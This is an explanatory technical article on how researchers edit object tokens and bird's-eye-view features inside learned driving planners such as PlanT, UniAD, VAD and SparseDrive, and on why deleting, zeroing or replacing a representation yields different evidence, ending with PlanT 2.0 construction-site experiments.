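# Interventions on object tokens and bird's-eye-view features in driving planners

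## How planners represent vehicles, roads and the space around them

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that computes where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds. Its output is usually a trajectory, a short series of points on the ground at fixed time steps. Engineers used to build planners mostly from hand-written rules, but a learned planner is a neural network trained on many hours of recorded driving. The vehicle it drives is called the ego vehicle, and other road users are called agents.

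Many driving planners compute an explicit description of the scene before they output a trajectory. It may be a list with one entry per car, a set of vectors that each represent one car or one lane line, or a grid of feature vectors covering the ground as seen from above, called bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. In a representation edit, a researcher changes this description directly, for instance by deleting one car from the list, then runs the rest of the network again and compares the two trajectories. If information about the deleted car still reaches the trajectory through another part of the network, an unchanged trajectory is only weak evidence that the planner ignores the car.

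PlanT, UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive, four designs from 2022 to 2024, cover most of the important ways to connect a planner's components. A recent survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it arranged detection, mapping and prediction around the final plan. The same example scene can illustrate all four designs. The ego vehicle follows a city lane. A lead car 15 metres ahead in the same lane is slowing down, and another car is parked at the kerb 20 metres ahead, just outside the lane.

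### Training by imitation, and two ways to test

All four planners learn by imitation. The training data pair each moment with what an expert driver did next, and training adjusts the network until its output lies close to the expert's. The plainest form is behavioural cloning, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe as ordinary supervised learning of a function from observations to expert actions. For a planner with $W$ future points, the core of the training loss is typically

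$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=1}^{W} \lVert \hat{w}_t - w_t \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{w}_t$ is the planned position and $w_t$ the expert's. PlanT and VAD both use this distance, alongside other terms. Nothing in the formula refers to the expert's reasons.

Studies often use one of two test beds, CARLA or nuScenes. CARLA is a driving simulator that allows closed-loop testing, in which the simulator executes the plan, the scene responds, and small errors can grow. Researchers usually summarize the results with the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. nuScenes is a dataset of 1,000 real drives of about 20 seconds each, filmed by six cameras. Researchers mostly use it for open-loop testing, in which they compare the plan with the recorded drive without executing it. The standard measure is L2 error, the distance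 in metres between planned and recorded positions one, two and three seconds ahead.

L2 error can be a misleading measure of planning quality. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) scored a trivial rule that drives straight on at the current speed. Its L2 error averaged 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.03 metres of a UniAD version given no information about the ego vehicle's motion. But the rule's trajectories crossed the road boundary 8.62% of the time, against 1.93% for UniAD. A good part of the rule's low error is explained by the dataset, 73.9% of which is straight driving. Closed-loop testing has a different limitation, because simulators differ from real streets.

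### PlanT: a list of boxes

PlanT has the simplest description of the four. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *PlanT*, give the network a list of rectangles on the ground, one for each vehicle within 30 metres and one for each segment of the route ahead. Each rectangle is six numbers. With invented but plausible values, the scene looks like this:

| Object | Type-specific value | x (m) | y (m) | Orientation | Width (m) | Length (m) |
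|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 6 (speed, m/s) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Parked car | 0 (speed, m/s) | 20 | −3 | 0 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Route segment | 0 (place in order) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Route segment | 1 (place in order) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 10 |

Positions are relative to the ego vehicle. The lane is present only as the route that the vehicle must follow. The list has no lane markings, kerbs or neighbouring lanes, so "editing the lane" in PlanT means editing the route. (The successor, PlanT 2.0, admits more kinds of object.)

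A linear projection turns each row into a longer vector, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the row as a vehicle or a route segment. The sum is an object token. An extra token, which doesn't represent an object, starts as the same learned vector in every scene and is used to collect the information needed for planning.

The tokens then exchange information through attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture. Learned matrices derive three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. As *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines it, the network takes the dot product of a token's query with every key, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new content is the weighted sum of the values:

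$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Suppose the collecting token attends to only three things, with scaled scores of 2 for the lead car, 0 for the parked car and 1 for the nearest route segment. The weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Without the lead car, they become about 0.27 for the parked car and 0.73 for the route segment. Deleting one object therefore changes the weights on the others, even though their own rows are unchanged.

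Self-attention lets the tokens of one set draw on each other, while cross-attention lets queries from one set draw on keys and values from another. PlanT uses only self-attention, in several layers. After the first layer, the parked car's token contains some information about the lead car, and the collecting token can pick up that information from it in the next layer. An experimenter can prevent this by removing the lead car's row before the first layer. PlanT also works from a single moment, so it has no memory of earlier frames in which the car was still present.

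After the last attention layer, the network appends a red-or-green flag for the next traffic light to the collecting token, so editing the tokens cannot change the flag. A small recurrent decoder then predicts four future waypoints from the two. Renz and colleagues also train the network to predict each vehicle's next speed, position and orientation from that vehicle's token, and they report that this extra task is crucial to performance.

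In its main form, PlanT is a privileged planner, meaning that it gets true positions from the simulator instead of estimating them with a perception module. On Longest6, a CARLA benchmark, it reached a driving score of 81.36, against 76.91 for the rule-based program it had learned to imitate. Removing the other vehicles' speeds from the input and retraining lowered the score to 72.34. With a perception module in place of the simulator's positions, PlanT scored 57.66. Part of that drop came from the module's limited coverage rather than from detection mistakes, because it detected no vehicles behind the ego vehicle and covered a narrower strip to each side.

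### UniAD: a grid that the planner reads again

UniAD, described in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), first converts the images from all cameras into one bird's-eye-view grid. At this stage, the lead car and the lane are each a pattern spread over some of the grid's cells.

Separate modules then extract objects from the grid using queries. Here a query is a persistent vector that gathers information about one thing by cross-attention, which is a slightly different sense from the one above. Track queries draw on the grid and their own states from earlier frames, and come to represent individual agents. Map queries draw on the grid and come to represent lanes, dividers and crossings. One query in the tracking module represents the ego vehicle.

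The motion module forecasts where the ego vehicle and other agents will go. Its queries, including the ego vehicle's, attend to the other agents, the map, and the grid around the current forecast's endpoint. An occupancy module predicts which cells agents will occupy in the future, using the grid features as queries and the agent features as keys and values. Finally, the planner adds an embedding of the navigation command (left, right or straight on) to the ego query from the motion module. The resulting query attends to the BEV grid again, and the planner decodes it into waypoints.

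The ego query uses the grid during tracking, motion forecasting and planning. If someone deletes the lead car's track query, the car's pattern remains in the grid, which the planner still uses. Hu and colleagues cite as an advantage of the design a case in which the trajectory stayed reasonable although tracking had missed some objects. A missed detection is much like a deleted track query, so the same case is a warning to experimenters that deleting a query may not remove the object's influence on the plan.

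In Hu and colleagues' ablation, adding the last read of the grid lowered the collision rate from 0.56% to 0.35% at one second, but only from 1.64% to 1.58% at three seconds. L2 error at three seconds rose slightly, from 1.71 to 1.81 metres. These results suggest that the planner gets something useful from the grid, mostly for the immediate future, but they don't show what it is.

UniAD's occupancy module can also affect the plan through a numerical optimiser, used at inference but not in training, that pushes the finished trajectory away from cells the module marks as filled. Hu and colleagues found fewer collisions with this step. When Li and colleagues re-ran the released model, the optimiser reduced collisions slightly, from 0.62% to 0.51%, but road-boundary crossings rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), who also re-ran it for *SparseDrive*, used their own collision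 measure and saw collisions rise from 0.25% to 0.61%. Anyone who edits UniAD's internals has to decide whether to leave the optimiser on, because with it on, a deleted car may still change the trajectory through the occupancy map. Scores from different papers are also not directly comparable. UniAD's average L2 error is 1.03 metres in the original paper and 0.73 metres in Sun and colleagues' table, optimiser included.

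### VAD and SparseDrive: an ego query that reads objects

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also builds a BEV grid, but its planner does not use the grid directly. 300 agent queries and 100 map elements of 20 points each gather their content from the grid. The agent queries then attend to one another and to the map, so that each agent's forecast can account for its neighbours and its lane. A learned ego query attends to the agent queries and then, once updated, to the map queries. A small network turns the results of both steps, together with the navigation command, into a trajectory.

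This makes VAD a nearly ideal subject for deletion experiments, since the lead car generally has to pass through the queries to affect the plan. However, agents attend to each other and to the map, so the parked car's query can carry some information about the lead car, and the lead car's query can carry some about the lane. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws these dependencies as a causal graph in which the map feeds the ego query both directly and through the agents. The planning head can also take ego status (the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and similar quantities) as an optional input. The version that Jiang and colleagues tested in CARLA also has a branch for traffic lights, which sends features from a crop of the front camera image straight to the planning head, so some image information reaches the plan without passing through any agent or map query.

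Jiang and colleagues also trained variants of VAD without one of the ego query's attention connections. Without attention to the map, average L2 error rose from 0.72 to 0.86 metres. Without attention to agents, it rose to 0.82 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.22% to 0.26%. These results show how well a network can plan when trained without a connection, but not how the finished VAD uses that connection. VAD's training loss penalises plans that come too close to agents or road boundaries, or that diverge from the lane's direction, so its dependence on cars and lanes does not come from imitation alone.

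Unlike VAD, some related planners read the BEV grid directly. In *PPAD* (2023), the ego query interacts with agents and the map, then reads BEV features to pick up fine geometric detail. BEV-Planner, a deliberately simple baseline by Li and colleagues, has no object queries to delete, and its ego query reads only the BEV grid.

In SparseDrive, Sun and colleagues replace the shared grid with a separate representation of each agent and map element. Each agent is a feature vector paired with a box described by 11 numbers (position, size, heading and velocity), and each map element is a feature vector paired with a line of points. The network projects points around each box into the camera images, samples the image features there, and refines the box in several rounds.

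Information about the lead car can also reach the plan in other ways. The network initializes the ego vehicle's vector with an average over the front camera's coarsest feature map, which Sun and colleagues explicitly intend as a fallback for obstacles that the detector misses. The lead car is in front of that camera, so the ego vector may contain some information about it before reading any agent vector. The ego and agent vectors then attend to their own stored histories from earlier frames, to one another, and to the map.

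SparseDrive then uses the result to predict trajectories for the agents and several candidate plans for the ego vehicle at the same time. A last step checks the candidates against the agents' predicted motion, sets the score of any colliding candidate to zero, and picks the best of the rest. Deleting the lead car therefore changes the attention that shapes the candidates and, separately, removes a reason to reject some of them. The rescoring step by itself cut collisions from 0.12% to 0.08% with almost no change in L2 error. Starting the ego vector from random values instead of the camera average raised collisions from 0.08% to 0.11%.

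| Planner | Source of the lead car's vector | What the ego vector reads | Other routes into the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT | Six numbers from the simulator | All object tokens | Traffic-light flag |
| UniAD | BEV grid | Agents, map and BEV grid | Occupancy optimiser |
| VAD | BEV grid | Agents, then map | Optional ego status; image features for traffic lights (CARLA version) |
| SparseDrive | Camera features | Own history, agents and map | Front-camera average; collision rescoring |

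### Cues that accompany the expert's actions

A network that copies trajectories can do so by relying on the wrong cues. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to brake from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road it fails, because the light stays off until the car brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked drives well, although it has less information. They call the problem causal misidentification, but the phrase in the paper's title, causal confusion, became the common term.

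The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from a near-photorealistic video-game environment, where one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out expert behaviour better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, lower being better) but drove worse. It scored 145 against 269 on distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the spread in collisions was wide.

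The brake light also shows the difference between observing and intervening. In recordings, the probability of braking when the light happens to be on, $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$, is close to one. An intervention measures $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, the probability of braking when someone switches the light on by hand and changes nothing else. A human driver carries on as before, while the confused network brakes. Testing the human shows what causes the expert's behaviour, which is a separate question from what causes the network's. Edits to a trained planner are interventions on the network, so by themselves they show what its plan depends on, but not whether a good driver's plan would depend on the same things.

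A planner that represents agents and lanes separately can be misled by a real part of the road. Tang and colleagues give the example of training data in which other cars brake mostly at intersections. A planner may then learn to slow down for the intersection itself. It would slow at empty intersections and might react late when the car ahead brakes in the middle of a block.

Li and colleagues replaced every camera image with a blank one in a VAD model that receives ego status in its planning head. Detection and mapping scores fell to zero, yet average L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed given to the model, the error rose to 3.19 metres. They conclude that ego status dominates the plan. The blank-image result is stronger evidence for this than the speed result, because a planner should plan a shorter path for a slower car, so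 part of the response to the edited speed is correct behaviour. The camera images did have some effect, since the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% without them.

Jiang and colleagues had anticipated the shortcut and left ego status out of their main nuScenes comparison. But Li and colleagues found that the released model behind that score still uses ego status earlier, when it builds the BEV features. When they reproduced the model without it, the average error was 1.25 metres instead of 0.72. UniAD takes in ego status the same way, and removing it raised the error from 0.66 metres to 1.03. The BEV grid in these models therefore carries information about the ego vehicle's own motion as well as its surroundings, and an experimenter who zeroes the grid to remove the cars and lanes may also remove some of the motion information.

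## What it means to delete or change part of a representation

To audit trained planners, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, write the plan as

$$a = f(Q, e)$$

where $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_N\}$ is the set of queries for agents and map elements, $e$ is the ego vehicle's own state, and $a$ is the trajectory. An edit is a function $m$ that turns $Q$ into $m(Q)$, and the edited plan is $a' = f(m(Q), e)$. The network's weights stay fixed, and so does everything the network computed before the edit. The researcher re-runs only what comes afterwards. Guo and colleagues, for example, store SparseDrive's detections and map once per frame, then run the planning module again for each agent they remove.

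Setting a query by hand is an intervention, just as switching on the brake light by hand is. The query no longer depends on the camera images, but later computations still depend on the query. If $a'$ differs from $a$, the edit caused the difference. It's harder to show that the car's absence caused it, because the network may be reacting to an unusual replacement vector.

The notation also omits some inputs. UniAD's planner is closer to $f(Q, B, e)$, where $B$ is the BEV grid, and SparseDrive's planner also takes boxes, stored frames and an average over the front camera's features. Replacing $Q$ with $m(Q)$ leaves these other inputs unchanged.

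Two controls help with any edit, an empty edit that should change nothing and a random edit of the same size. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used both in *LaWanle*, a study of why driving models fail turns at junctions. They intervened outside the network, on the car's pose and on the finished plan, but the same controls apply to edits inside it. First they checked that an empty intervention reproduced the stored run exactly. (A planner that draws random numbers passes this check only if the researcher fixes those numbers.) They then rotated the plans in failed turns to correct the car's heading error, and 36 of 71 turns finished cleanly. Rotating by the same angle in a random direction fixed only 3. Without the random rotation, a reader couldn't tell whether the correction mattered or whether any disturbance of that size would have helped.

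### Ways to edit one object

The lead car in the example scene is 15 metres ahead, in the ego vehicle's lane. People might loosely describe several different edits to it as "removing" or "perturbing" the car.

| Edit | What the researcher does | What is left in the lead car's place |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute change | Sets its distance to 30 m before the network embeds it | A normal token for a car farther away |
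| Dropping | Takes its token out of the set | Nothing |
| Attention mask | Stops chosen modules from attending to it | The original vector, hidden from those modules |
| Zeroing | Replaces its vector with zeros | A zero vector that can still receive attention |
| Mean replacement | Substitutes an average over many scenes | A generic vector |
| Resampling | Substitutes a vector from another scene | A real vector that describes something else |
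| Noise | Adds random numbers to its vector | A blurred version of the original |

Attribute changes are the easiest to interpret. In PlanT, the researcher changes a number in the car's row before the network turns it into a token. As long as the new row describes a plausible car, the token could have appeared in training. The size of the edit can also be stated in physical units, such as metres or metres per second.

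A learned query has no entry for "distance", so this kind of edit is mostly unavailable in UniAD and VAD. SparseDrive is a partial exception because it gives each agent an explicit box of 11 numbers. Sun and colleagues store sizes as logarithms, so doubling a car's length means adding about 0.69 to the stored value. They store heading as a sine and a cosine, which have to change together. Moving the box doesn't change the accompanying feature vector, which the detector sampled from the images around the old position, so the two would no longer match.

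Dropping a token comes closest to the ordinary meaning of deletion. In PlanT, this only requires removing a row, because the network accepts any number of objects. SparseDrive has 900 agent slots, and its planning module attends to the 50 most confident detections. If a researcher removes the lead car before that selection, the 51st detection takes its place, so the edit also adds an object, though usually one detected with low confidence. Removing the car after the selection avoids this.

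An attention mask sets a token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. For the module that would have read the token, this is identical to dropping it. A mask can also apply to one reader at a time. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on removing unwanted behaviour from trained networks, similarly cuts single connections by computing one component's value as if a particular source were zero, while other components still receive the source's true value. In PlanT, a researcher could stop only the collecting token from attending to the lead car, which could still influence it indirectly through the parked car's token. Comparing this edit with a full deletion would separate the lead car's direct influence from its indirect influence.

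### Why zeroing is not deletion

Suppose an ego query gives the same scores as in the earlier attention example: 2 for the lead car (car A), 1 for the route and 0 for the parked car (car B). Zeroing car A then gives different weights from dropping it:

| | Car A | Route | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| A dropped | none | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| A's key and value set to zero | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

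A zero key gives a score of zero, whatever the query is. But a score of zero is not a weight of zero, because $\exp(0) = 1$. Car A now gets the same weight as car B, and that weight goes to a value vector of zeros:

$$0.576\,v_{\text{route}} + 0.212\,v_B + 0.212 \cdot 0 = 0.788\,(0.731\,v_{\text{route}} + 0.269\,v_B)$$

The output points in the same direction as after a true deletion but is 0.788 times as long. In general, the factor is $S/(S+1)$, where $S$ is the sum of $\exp(\text{score})$ over the remaining tokens. The factor is 0.98 when 50 remaining tokens all score zero, so the difference hardly matters, but it drops to 0.21 when there are two remaining tokens that each score −2.

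Zeroing is most misleading for objects that the planner ignores. If car A had scored −4 instead of 2, its original weight would have been about 0.005, and dropping it would have changed almost nothing. Zeroing it would raise its score to 0 and still shrink the output by 21%. A researcher could see the plan change and conclude that the planner had relied on the car, when the edit itself had raised the car's attention weight.

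The example simplifies a real layer by leaving out biases and position embeddings, and it uses only one layer with one attention head. The key and value biases matter little. A key bias adds the same amount to every score, which the softmax cancels. The attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector to the output however they are distributed. The effect of later layers is harder to predict. They combine the output with the ego query's previous content and usually rescale the result, so a shorter attention output doesn't necessarily produce a shorter plan.

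Position embeddings are a bigger problem. Many planners keep an object's position apart from its content and add it to the key just before attention. *VLAD* (2025), a system that pairs VAD with a vision-language model, includes the equation for VAD's ego-agent attention:

$$Q'_{\text{ego}} = \text{TransDec}(q = Q_{\text{ego}},\; k = Q_a,\; v = Q_a,\; q_{\text{pos}} = PE_1(p_{\text{ego}}),\; k_{\text{pos}} = PE_1(p_a))$$

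The agent queries $Q_a$ supply the keys and values, while the agents' positions $p_a$ enter the keys through a separate term, $k_{\text{pos}}$. Setting one agent's query to zero therefore leaves its position in the key, so the ego query can still give weight to an object 15 metres ahead even though its value is now zero. In the example, if position alone gave car A a score of 1.5, its weight would be 0.547 and the output would shrink to 0.453 of the deletion result. The leftover position could also reduce the error, because an irrelevant car far from the route might keep a low score on position alone.

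UniAD also supplies an agent's position separately from its query. Hu and colleagues add position embeddings to the agent queries in the motion module, and the occupancy module takes each agent's position as a separate input alongside its track query. Of the four planners, only PlanT encodes an object's position in the token itself.

In SparseDrive, zeroing an agent's feature appears to leave its box in place. Sun and colleagues pass features and boxes to the planner as two separate arrays, and the detector's attention layers use the embedded box as the position encoding. ad_official (2025), in *[DiffusionDrive][nuscenes] [motion_plan_head] V13MotionPlanningHead*, a developer's code walkthrough of a later planner with the same inputs, describes the same separation inside the planning module, with features as keys and values and box embeddings as key positions. Guo and colleagues zero the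 feature and describe no change to the box. If the box is unchanged, the planner would lose the detector's learned summary of the lead car but keep its position, size, heading and velocity.

The box can also affect which plan is chosen. SparseDrive predicts a trajectory for every agent slot, including one whose feature has been zeroed, and in the code that ad_official describes, the forecast starts from the sum of the feature and the box embedding. The collision check then compares the ego vehicle's candidate plans with each agent's two most confident forecasts. A lead car with a zeroed feature could therefore still cause the planner to reject a candidate. To remove the car completely, a researcher would have to remove its feature, box and forecast together.

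### Choosing what to put in place of the vector

Guo and colleagues formally define the intervention as replacing a query with a "mean query or null token", but their test on SparseDrive uses zeros. A zero vector would work as a null token if the network had learned in training that zeros mean absence, but Sun and colleagues describe no such training for SparseDrive. Researchers who study language models have examined the choice of replacement value more closely than driving researchers. They call replacing an internal value *ablation*, and they usually ablate components such as attention heads rather than objects.

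The main objection to replacing a component's output with zero is that zero is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for that output. *Circuit Breaking* adds that an unusual zero can itself be a strong signal to later components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both zeros and means when cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. With zeros, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. The paper suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into states unlike those of training.

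Mean replacement swaps a value for its average over a reference set. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. The argument for the mean is that it is the best general guess at a withheld value. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that means and resampled values delete only the information that varies across the reference set and keep what is constant. If every vector in the set represents a car, the mean still encodes the presence of a car. Mean replacement is therefore much better suited to testing whether the lead car's particular speed and position matter than to testing what the planner would do on an empty road.

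An average of real vectors can also describe something impossible. SparseDrive's boxes, for example, represent heading as (sine, cosine). If one car drives in the ego vehicle's direction at 10 metres per second and another drives the opposite way at the same speed, their headings are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), which isn't a possible heading. The average velocity is also zero, so the averaged box describes a stationary car even though both cars were moving. The entries of learned features are harder to interpret, but their averages aren't guaranteed to be any more sensible.

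Resampling avoids impossible averages because the replacement comes from a real scene. In a driving planner, though, the replacement represents another real object, so swapping the lead car's vector for a parked van's substitutes a van for the car instead of deleting the car. The result also depends on which vector the researcher draws, and averaging over many draws reduces this dependence. Guo and colleagues propose a related method that runs the planner once with each of a set of typical context vectors and averages the resulting plans. This keeps each run realistic, but if half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average goes through it.

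The most faithful replacement would come from a scene that is identical except that the car is missing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares this method, called counterfactual ablation, with several others. A simulator can render the same moment with and without the car, but in a recorded drive someone would first have to edit the car out of the images. Optimal ablation, the method the paper is named after, instead searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least. In a planner, this would be the vector that keeps plans closest to the expert's on average, so that the remaining error comes more from the missing information than from the unfamiliar input.

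Planners like VAD and SparseDrive may also already contain vectors that can represent an absent agent. They have many more agent slots than a typical street has agents, and most slots get a low detection score. The planner receives vectors from these low-scoring slots in every scene, and they usually represent empty road. Replacing an agent's vector with one of them seems better than replacing it with zeros, provided that the researcher also copies that slot's box or position.

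Adding noise to an object's vector measures how sensitive the plan is to disturbance. It doesn't show what would happen without the object, because the original vector is still there beneath the noise. The average distance that the plan moves is also above zero for almost any object the planner uses, since distances can't be negative and shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. The average for the lead car is therefore hard to interpret without the averages for other objects under noise of the same size.

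The effect of the replacement value depends on how much of the network the researcher replaces. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested zeros, means and resampled values on circuits, small sets of components that seem to produce a particular prediction in a language model. Replacing only the circuit gave results that differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods. But keeping the circuit and replacing everything else preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. If planners behave similarly, the replacement value matters less when removing one car from a busy scene than when keeping one car and replacing the rest.

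### What remains elsewhere in the network

A researcher also has to choose where to make the edit. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extracts several internal representations from UniAD and VAD to generate explanations of the driving in conversational language. These are the BEV grid, a track token for each detected object (its position and past path), a motion token for each object (its predicted future) and the planned trajectory. Any of them could be edited, but the later the edit, the more modules have already used the original. The paper's language model was trained to predict the number, positions and speeds of objects from the tokens, and it learned to do so, which shows that the tokens contain that information. Decoding doesn't show that the planner uses the information, so researchers need to edit the tokens as well.

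In UniAD, the effect of a deletion depends heavily on where it is made. Suppose the researcher deletes the lead car's track query after tracking and before motion forecasting. The motion module can no longer attend to the car. The occupancy module loses it too, because Hu and colleagues compute each agent's future occupancy by multiplying that agent's features with the grid's, so an agent with no features gets no occupancy map of its own. The optimiser then has much less information for avoiding the car. The planner still reads the car's pattern in the grid, however. This pattern is a residual trace, meaning information about an edited object that survives in other tokens or BEV cells.

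| Edit to the lead car in UniAD | What loses the car | What still holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete its track query before motion forecasting | Attention between agents; its own occupancy map | BEV grid; possibly the ego query and other agents' queries |
| Mask only the ego query's attention to it | The ego query's direct view of the track query | All of the above, plus other agents' forecasts and the occupancy map |
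| Zero the grid cells under it after tracking | Later reads of those cells | Its track query; possibly the ego query and nearby cells |

Removing a car from the grid as well is difficult. UniAD's grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre across and holding 256 numbers. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide covers roughly 9 by 4 cells, but the network that builds the grid can spread information about the car into cells around it. Editing only the cells the car covers may therefore leave some of that information in place, and editing a wider area also removes information about the lane.

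In *PPAD*, the ego query samples a few points in the grid around the ego vehicle's expected location at each future step, so a trace left in the grid can matter more for some deleted cars than for others. The lead car's trace lies almost exactly where the query samples, while the query would probably never sample the trace of a car in the next street.

In planners without a shared grid, traces of a deleted object can remain in the representations of neighbouring objects. SparseDrive's detector refines its agents in six rounds, and in five of them the agents attend to one another. The parked car's feature vector may therefore already contain information about the lead car when it reaches the planning module, and deleting the lead car at that point can't remove it. A deletion is complete only if it is made before any two representations interact, which PlanT's list of objects allows and a camera-based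 planner generally doesn't.

The ego state $e$ can also retain information about a deleted object. If the ego vehicle has slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second because of the lead car, deleting the lead car leaves the speed in $e$ at 6. A planner that extrapolates from its current speed will still plan a short path, so the deletion will seem to have little effect.

### Editing one frame or many

PlanT has no memory, so one edit is enough for one plan. A planner with memory still has stored information about the car from earlier frames, so editing only the current frame measures what the newest information adds. To find out how the planner would drive if it had never represented the car, the researcher has to repeat the edit over successive frames.

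UniAD tends to restore deleted objects. At every frame, 900 detection queries search the grid for new objects, and a detection with a score above 0.4 starts a new track. If a researcher deletes the lead car's track query once, the car will probably return in the next frame under a new identity and without its history. Zeroing the query instead may have an even briefer effect, because track queries read the grid again at each frame and can pick the car up from there. UniAD removes a track only after its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, so that real cars are not lost during brief occlusions, and this delay would also preserve a zeroed track. To keep the car deleted, the researcher therefore has to remove the original track and any later track at the same place.

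SparseDrive stores histories of the last three frames, so a lead car's vector could regain some of its earlier content after being zeroed. The ego vehicle's stored vectors may also contain information about the car, because the ego vector could attend to it in the frames they come from. The detector also carries 600 agent instances forward from one frame to the next.

Guo and colleagues emptied the planning module's memory queue before every frame, which kept frames independent and made the audit reproducible. The queue is also empty at the start of every drive, so this state occurs in normal use. However, the results then describe SparseDrive without its history, which is important to its performance. When Sun and colleagues trained a version without attention to past frames, average L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.77 metres.

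Both open-loop and closed-loop tests limit what a persistent edit can achieve. If a researcher deletes the lead car from every frame of an open-loop test, the recorded vehicle still brakes for it, so its speed still reflects the deleted car. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's speed can recover, but the vehicle may drive into the car unless the researcher also removes it from the simulator.

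In closed-loop testing, the effects of a short edit also last longer. When Gao and colleagues held a wrong plan for half a second inside a junction, the car moved sideways by at most 0.1 metres but turned by 3 to 6 degrees, which was enough to make the model fail some turns it otherwise completed. An edit to one object could have a similar delayed effect, because every later frame starts from the position and heading that the edited plan produced.

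## Moving, adding and removing objects in PlanT 2.0

PlanT is the easiest of the four planners to edit cleanly because it uses a readable list of objects. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) made the fullest study of such edits in *PlanT 2.0*. They rebuilt PlanT for a harder version of the CARLA simulator, checked that it drove well, and altered its inputs to find out why it still failed in some situations.

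### What PlanT 2.0 changed

The original PlanT ignored pedestrians and stop signs. PlanT 2.0 represents five classes of object in addition to vehicles: pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights. Each object is a box with a position, orientation, size and speed, and a separate linear projection for each class turns the box into an object token. The box for a red light or stop sign is at the line where the ego vehicle has to stop, and it's included in the input only while the light or sign applies to that vehicle.

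Some details of the object list affect which edits make sense. The list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, so the network never received a pedestrian with a speed of zero in training. Static objects come only from construction sites. Traffic cones and warning signs share the static object label, so the network can tell them apart only by the size and placement of their boxes.

Three further tokens describe the setting. One encodes the route as 20 points a metre apart. Another encodes the speed limit, with one state for each of the four limits that CARLA uses. The third encodes the road layout. An image network (ResNet-18) produces this single token from a small image showing the drivable road, solid lines and broken lines in the 64-by-64-metre square around the vehicle. A researcher can't remove one lane from the finished token but could edit the image before the network encodes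 it. The ego vehicle's speed is not an input.

The output has two parts. Twenty path points, spaced a metre apart, determine the steering. Eight waypoints, spaced a quarter of a second apart, determine the speed. The controller computes the target speed from the third and fourth waypoints:

$$v = \frac{\lVert w_4 - w_3 \rVert}{0.25\ \text{s}}$$

A gap of 2.5 metres therefore corresponds to a speed of 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. The split lets experimenters measure an edit's effect on the vehicle's planned path separately from its effect on planned speed.

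PlanT 2.0 was trained on about 500,000 samples to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes with one traffic scenario each, it reached a driving score of 92.4, against 97.0 for PDM-Lite. On Longest6 v2 it scored 74.7, slightly above PDM-Lite's 73. It fell much further behind on CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, scoring 28.6 against PDM-Lite's 61.6 on a version of the driving score adapted to long routes. PlanT 2.0 is still a strong planner by the standards of the field, so its failures are unlikely to come from poor training in general. Many of its failures on Bench2Drive happened when the vehicle had to steer around an obstacle, and most of the edits concern such scenes.

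### Construction sites, cones and a mailbox

In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a large warning sign and a set of cones block the ego vehicle's lane, so it has to leave the lane to get past. Gerstenecker and colleagues altered one such scene in three ways.

They first moved the whole site into the opposite lane. A competent driver would continue in the now-clear lane, but the model planned a detour as if the site were still ahead. They then moved the site to the right of the ego lane, beside the road, and the model again adjusted its path even though the site was not in the way. Finally, they put the site back, removed the cones and left the warning sign standing in the lane. A driver would go around the sign, but the model planned no avoidance.

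The last edit shows that the avoidance depended on the cones, since nothing else in the input changed. The other two show that the model reacts to a construction site without properly accounting for which lane the site is in. Missing information can't explain this, because the box positions and the 20 route points are together enough to determine whether the site is on the route.

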